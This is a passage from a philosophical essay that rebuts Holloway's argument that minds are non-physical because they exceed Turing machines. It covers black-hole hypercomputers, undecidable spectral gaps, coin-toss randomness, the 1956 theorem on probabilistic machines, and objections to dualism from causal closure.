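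In a 2019 article, Copeland and Shagrir report Németi's claim that the hole's rotation would save her from being torn apart. But John Earman and John Norton calculated that the signals would gain so much energy that a single one might destroy her. The computer would also need unlimited memory and have to run forever. Németi's group has suggested answers to some of these problems. A participant in *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth* quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement that such spacetimes satisfy Einstein's equations, but that nobody knows whether ours is one.

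This imaginary oracle consists of a computer, a traveller and a black hole, all of which are physical. Turing's theorems don't rule it out, and if it could exist, step 6 would be false, though nobody proposes that human brains work this way. Potgieter (2004), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, is sceptical of claims to have broken the Turing barrier, and emphasises that any reasonable model of computation has its own halting problem.

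In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf found an undecidable question about materials. Some materials have a definite jump, called the *spectral gap*, between the lowest possible energy and the next level, while in others the levels continue upwards from the lowest without a break. The gap affects many of a material's properties. Cubitt and his colleagues showed how to turn any program into a description of the forces between neighbouring atoms in an endless flat sheet. Whether the sheet has a gap depends on whether the program halts, so no algorithm can always determine from the forces whether a gap exists.

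The super-bold thesis is false for this material, which its inventors admit is highly artificial, but the bold thesis is unaffected. A real sheet has finitely many atoms, so a Turing machine could calculate its energy levels to any accuracy. A larger sheet made in the same way might behave quite differently, and no program can calculate in general how large a sheet must be for its behaviour to change. An experimenter who measured one sheet would learn only about sheets of that size, so she couldn't use it as an oracle.

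The physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They expect a final theory of physics to consist of axioms from which physicists could calculate how space and time arise. Theorems of Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Chaitin limit what any such system can prove or define. From these limits, the physicists infer that some facts about the universe are accessible only through "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

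This doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a world without being able to prove every truth about it. No algorithm can decide which patterns in the Game of Life eventually die out, yet a laptop can run the game one generation at a time. Similarly, a final theory might be unable to settle some questions about the endless future and still determine everything that happens next. It is also unclear how people would acquire non-algorithmic understanding, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that they have any. If Faizal and Krauss were right, Holloway's argument would be weaker, because the physical world itself would do what no algorithm can.

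### Coin tosses

A much more ordinary object, a coin, seems to refute step 6 as Holloway states it. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) imagines living forever and tossing a fair coin every day. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, and the tosses have probability zero of matching the endless output of any particular program. As with Martin-Löf's tests, it follows that the tosses form an uncomputable sequence with probability 1.

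A coin is physical, and Holloway says that nothing seems mysterious about the mechanics of flipping one. If those mechanics determine how each toss lands, we can replace the coin with radioactive atoms, whose decay is random according to standard quantum theory.

Pruss considers the objection that he will die after about 30,000 tosses at most, and that no machine can last for ever either. Any finite list of results is computable, but Pruss points out that this makes the physical thesis trivial. It would also make step 4 false, because a lifetime of speech is finite too. Holloway therefore has to imagine that people could go on speaking for ever, and the same assumption would allow the coin to be tossed for ever.

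He can repair step 6 by changing it to the claim that, for every physical system, a Turing machine that can toss a fair coin produces the same results with the same probabilities, to any required accuracy. Such a machine matches Pruss's coin by tossing its own. The two sequences will differ, but so would the sequences from two ordinary coins. Step 4 must then become the claim that people do something no Turing machine can do even with a coin.

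This change does little to weaken Holloway's argument. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that random choices do not let a machine compute new functions, provided that the probabilities are computable. Suppose that a program with a fair coin answers every question correctly with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary program can find the same answers without a coin. It works through every possible result of one toss, then two, then three, and so on, recording which answer each leads to. If five of the eight possible results of three tosses lead to "yes", for example, then "yes" has a probability of at least 5/8 and must be right.

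The theorem also covers programs with only a small chance of answering every question correctly. Some sequence of opening tosses raises that chance above a half, and the ordinary program can have that sequence built in. This program exists even if nobody knows which sequence that is.

The same method works for a biased coin if a program can calculate the bias, but the result can be different if the bias is uncomputable. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability Ω, the number whose binary digits solve the halting problem. The proportion of heads would slowly reveal those digits, though the first 20 would take roughly a trillion tosses. Such a coin would be a physical oracle. But no finite number of tosses could distinguish it from a coin with a slightly different, computable bias, so its owner could not know that its bias was Ω.

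No Turing machine can exactly copy what an ordinary coin does, but the coin's results don't tell anyone which programs halt. To establish that people have an oracle, Holloway must therefore show that they are reliably right about questions that no program can answer, not just that their behaviour is uncomputable.

### The evidence is all physical

Even with probabilities included, step 6 conflicts with step 4 when applied to people. For example, a proofreader in a sealed room receives manuscripts through a slot and switches on a green lamp if the text is correct and a red one if it isn't. Everything that leaves the room is physical, and so are the movements of her finger on the switch.

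If step 6 covers everything that bodies do, it covers the proofreader's room. Some Turing machine with a coin would then switch on the same lamps with the same probabilities. If the proofreader is reliable, the 1956 theorem implies that an ordinary Turing machine could sort the manuscripts equally well. She would not be doing anything that a Turing machine cannot do, so steps 4 and 5 would be false. The same applies to speech, computer programs and mathematical proofs, because people produce all of them by moving their bodies. On this reading, Holloway's premises contradict each other, and his conclusion follows from them because any statement follows from contradictory premises.

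He could avoid the contradiction by exempting human bodies, or any body that a mind controls. But an opponent would ask why these bodies are exempt when stomachs and rivers are not. The argument was supposed to show that minds differ from other physical things, and this version of step 6 assumes that they do.

### Matter left to itself

A dualist has a better reply. Scientists state many laws on the condition that nothing interferes. Catching a thrown ball doesn't disprove the rule that thrown balls follow a parabola. Step 6 could likewise mean that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system *on which nothing non-physical acts*. This reading doesn't assume that non-physical things exist. If no Turing machine can copy what the proofreader does, it follows that something non-physical is acting on her.

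This version of the argument is valid and its premises are consistent, but it needs evidence that a brain left to itself is computable. Nobody can remove a person's mind and see what the brain does without it, so the dualist has to generalise from simpler things, such as gases, crystals and neurons in a dish. That generalisation would be reasonable, but it is just as good a reason to think that living brains are computable and that step 4 is false. If people nevertheless turned out to do something no Turing machine can do, the generalisation would have failed for living brains, and it would no longer be clear that it held for brains left to themselves.

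Astronomers twice faced a similar choice. In the 1840s they found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path because an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Mercury's orbit also turned more than Newton's theory allowed, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers looked for another planet, but Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the difference. Uncomputable behaviour in people could likewise come from an unknown physical process or from a mistake in the known laws, so a dualist would have to explain why a non-physical cause is more likely than either.

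A non-physical cause would also have to move the proofreader's finger. In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how the soul could move the body if the soul was only a thinking thing, since one thing seemed to move another by pushing it, which required contact and a surface. Descartes compared the soul's action to heaviness, which people thought of as moving a stone downwards without pushing against it. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to believe that the soul was material than that something immaterial could move a body.

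Her objection assumed that a cause must push on what it moves, a view physicists have since abandoned. A magnet attracts iron without touching it, and physicists describe the effect with a field that has no surface. If causes don't have to push, a soul's lack of a surface doesn't prove that it has no effects.

A stronger objection comes from the *causal closure* of physics, the principle that earlier physical events determine every physical event, or at least its probability. If it is true, a non-physical mind makes no difference to what anyone says or writes. Much of the evidence for it comes from physiology. Around 1900, researchers shut dogs and then people in sealed chambers and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about one per cent. Later studies of nerves explained their signals by the movement of charged atoms, without any special mental force.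 None of this rules out a non-physical mind pushing slightly on a few molecules, which the chambers could not have detected. Causal closure is therefore well supported but not proved, and a dualist can reject it without contradiction.

Some dualists propose that the mind affects matter without pushing it, by choosing between outcomes that quantum mechanics leaves to chance. Turing had a similar idea as a young man. In a 1932 essay that Hodges quotes, he wrote of "a will which is able to determine the action of atoms" in a small part of the brain.

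This suggestion cannot help Holloway's argument. If the mind's choices follow the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts, and a program can calculate those probabilities, then the person is equivalent to a Turing machine that can flip a coin. By the 1956 theorem, she could not reliably answer any set of questions that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. To give her that ability, the mind would have to change the probabilities in her brain, at least for some questions. Physicists could in principle detect the change, though it might be hopelessly difficult in practice.

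If they did detect it, they might not call the cause non-physical. Fox quotes Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who ask why we wouldn't then decide that "we had discovered a new sort of physical event". History gives this some support, since physicists have often added new forces and particles when existing theories failed. But a dualist can fairly complain that if everything with physical effects counts as physical, no discovery could count against physicalism.

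A more sensible test would be how the new cause behaved. If certain arrangements of atoms followed an uncomputable law whether or not they belonged to a thinking person, physicists would add the law to their textbooks, as Penrose hopes they will. But suppose the effect appeared only when a person understood a question, and was the same whether she read the question in English or heard it in Swiss German. The atoms involved would be very different in the two cases, and it might be impossible to describe the effect without mentioning what she understood. It would then be reasonable to call the cause non-physical.

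Uncomputability doesn't help to tell the physical from the non-physical. Penrose's toy universe follows an uncomputable law even though it contains no minds. An immaterial soul that only added whole numbers would be computable.
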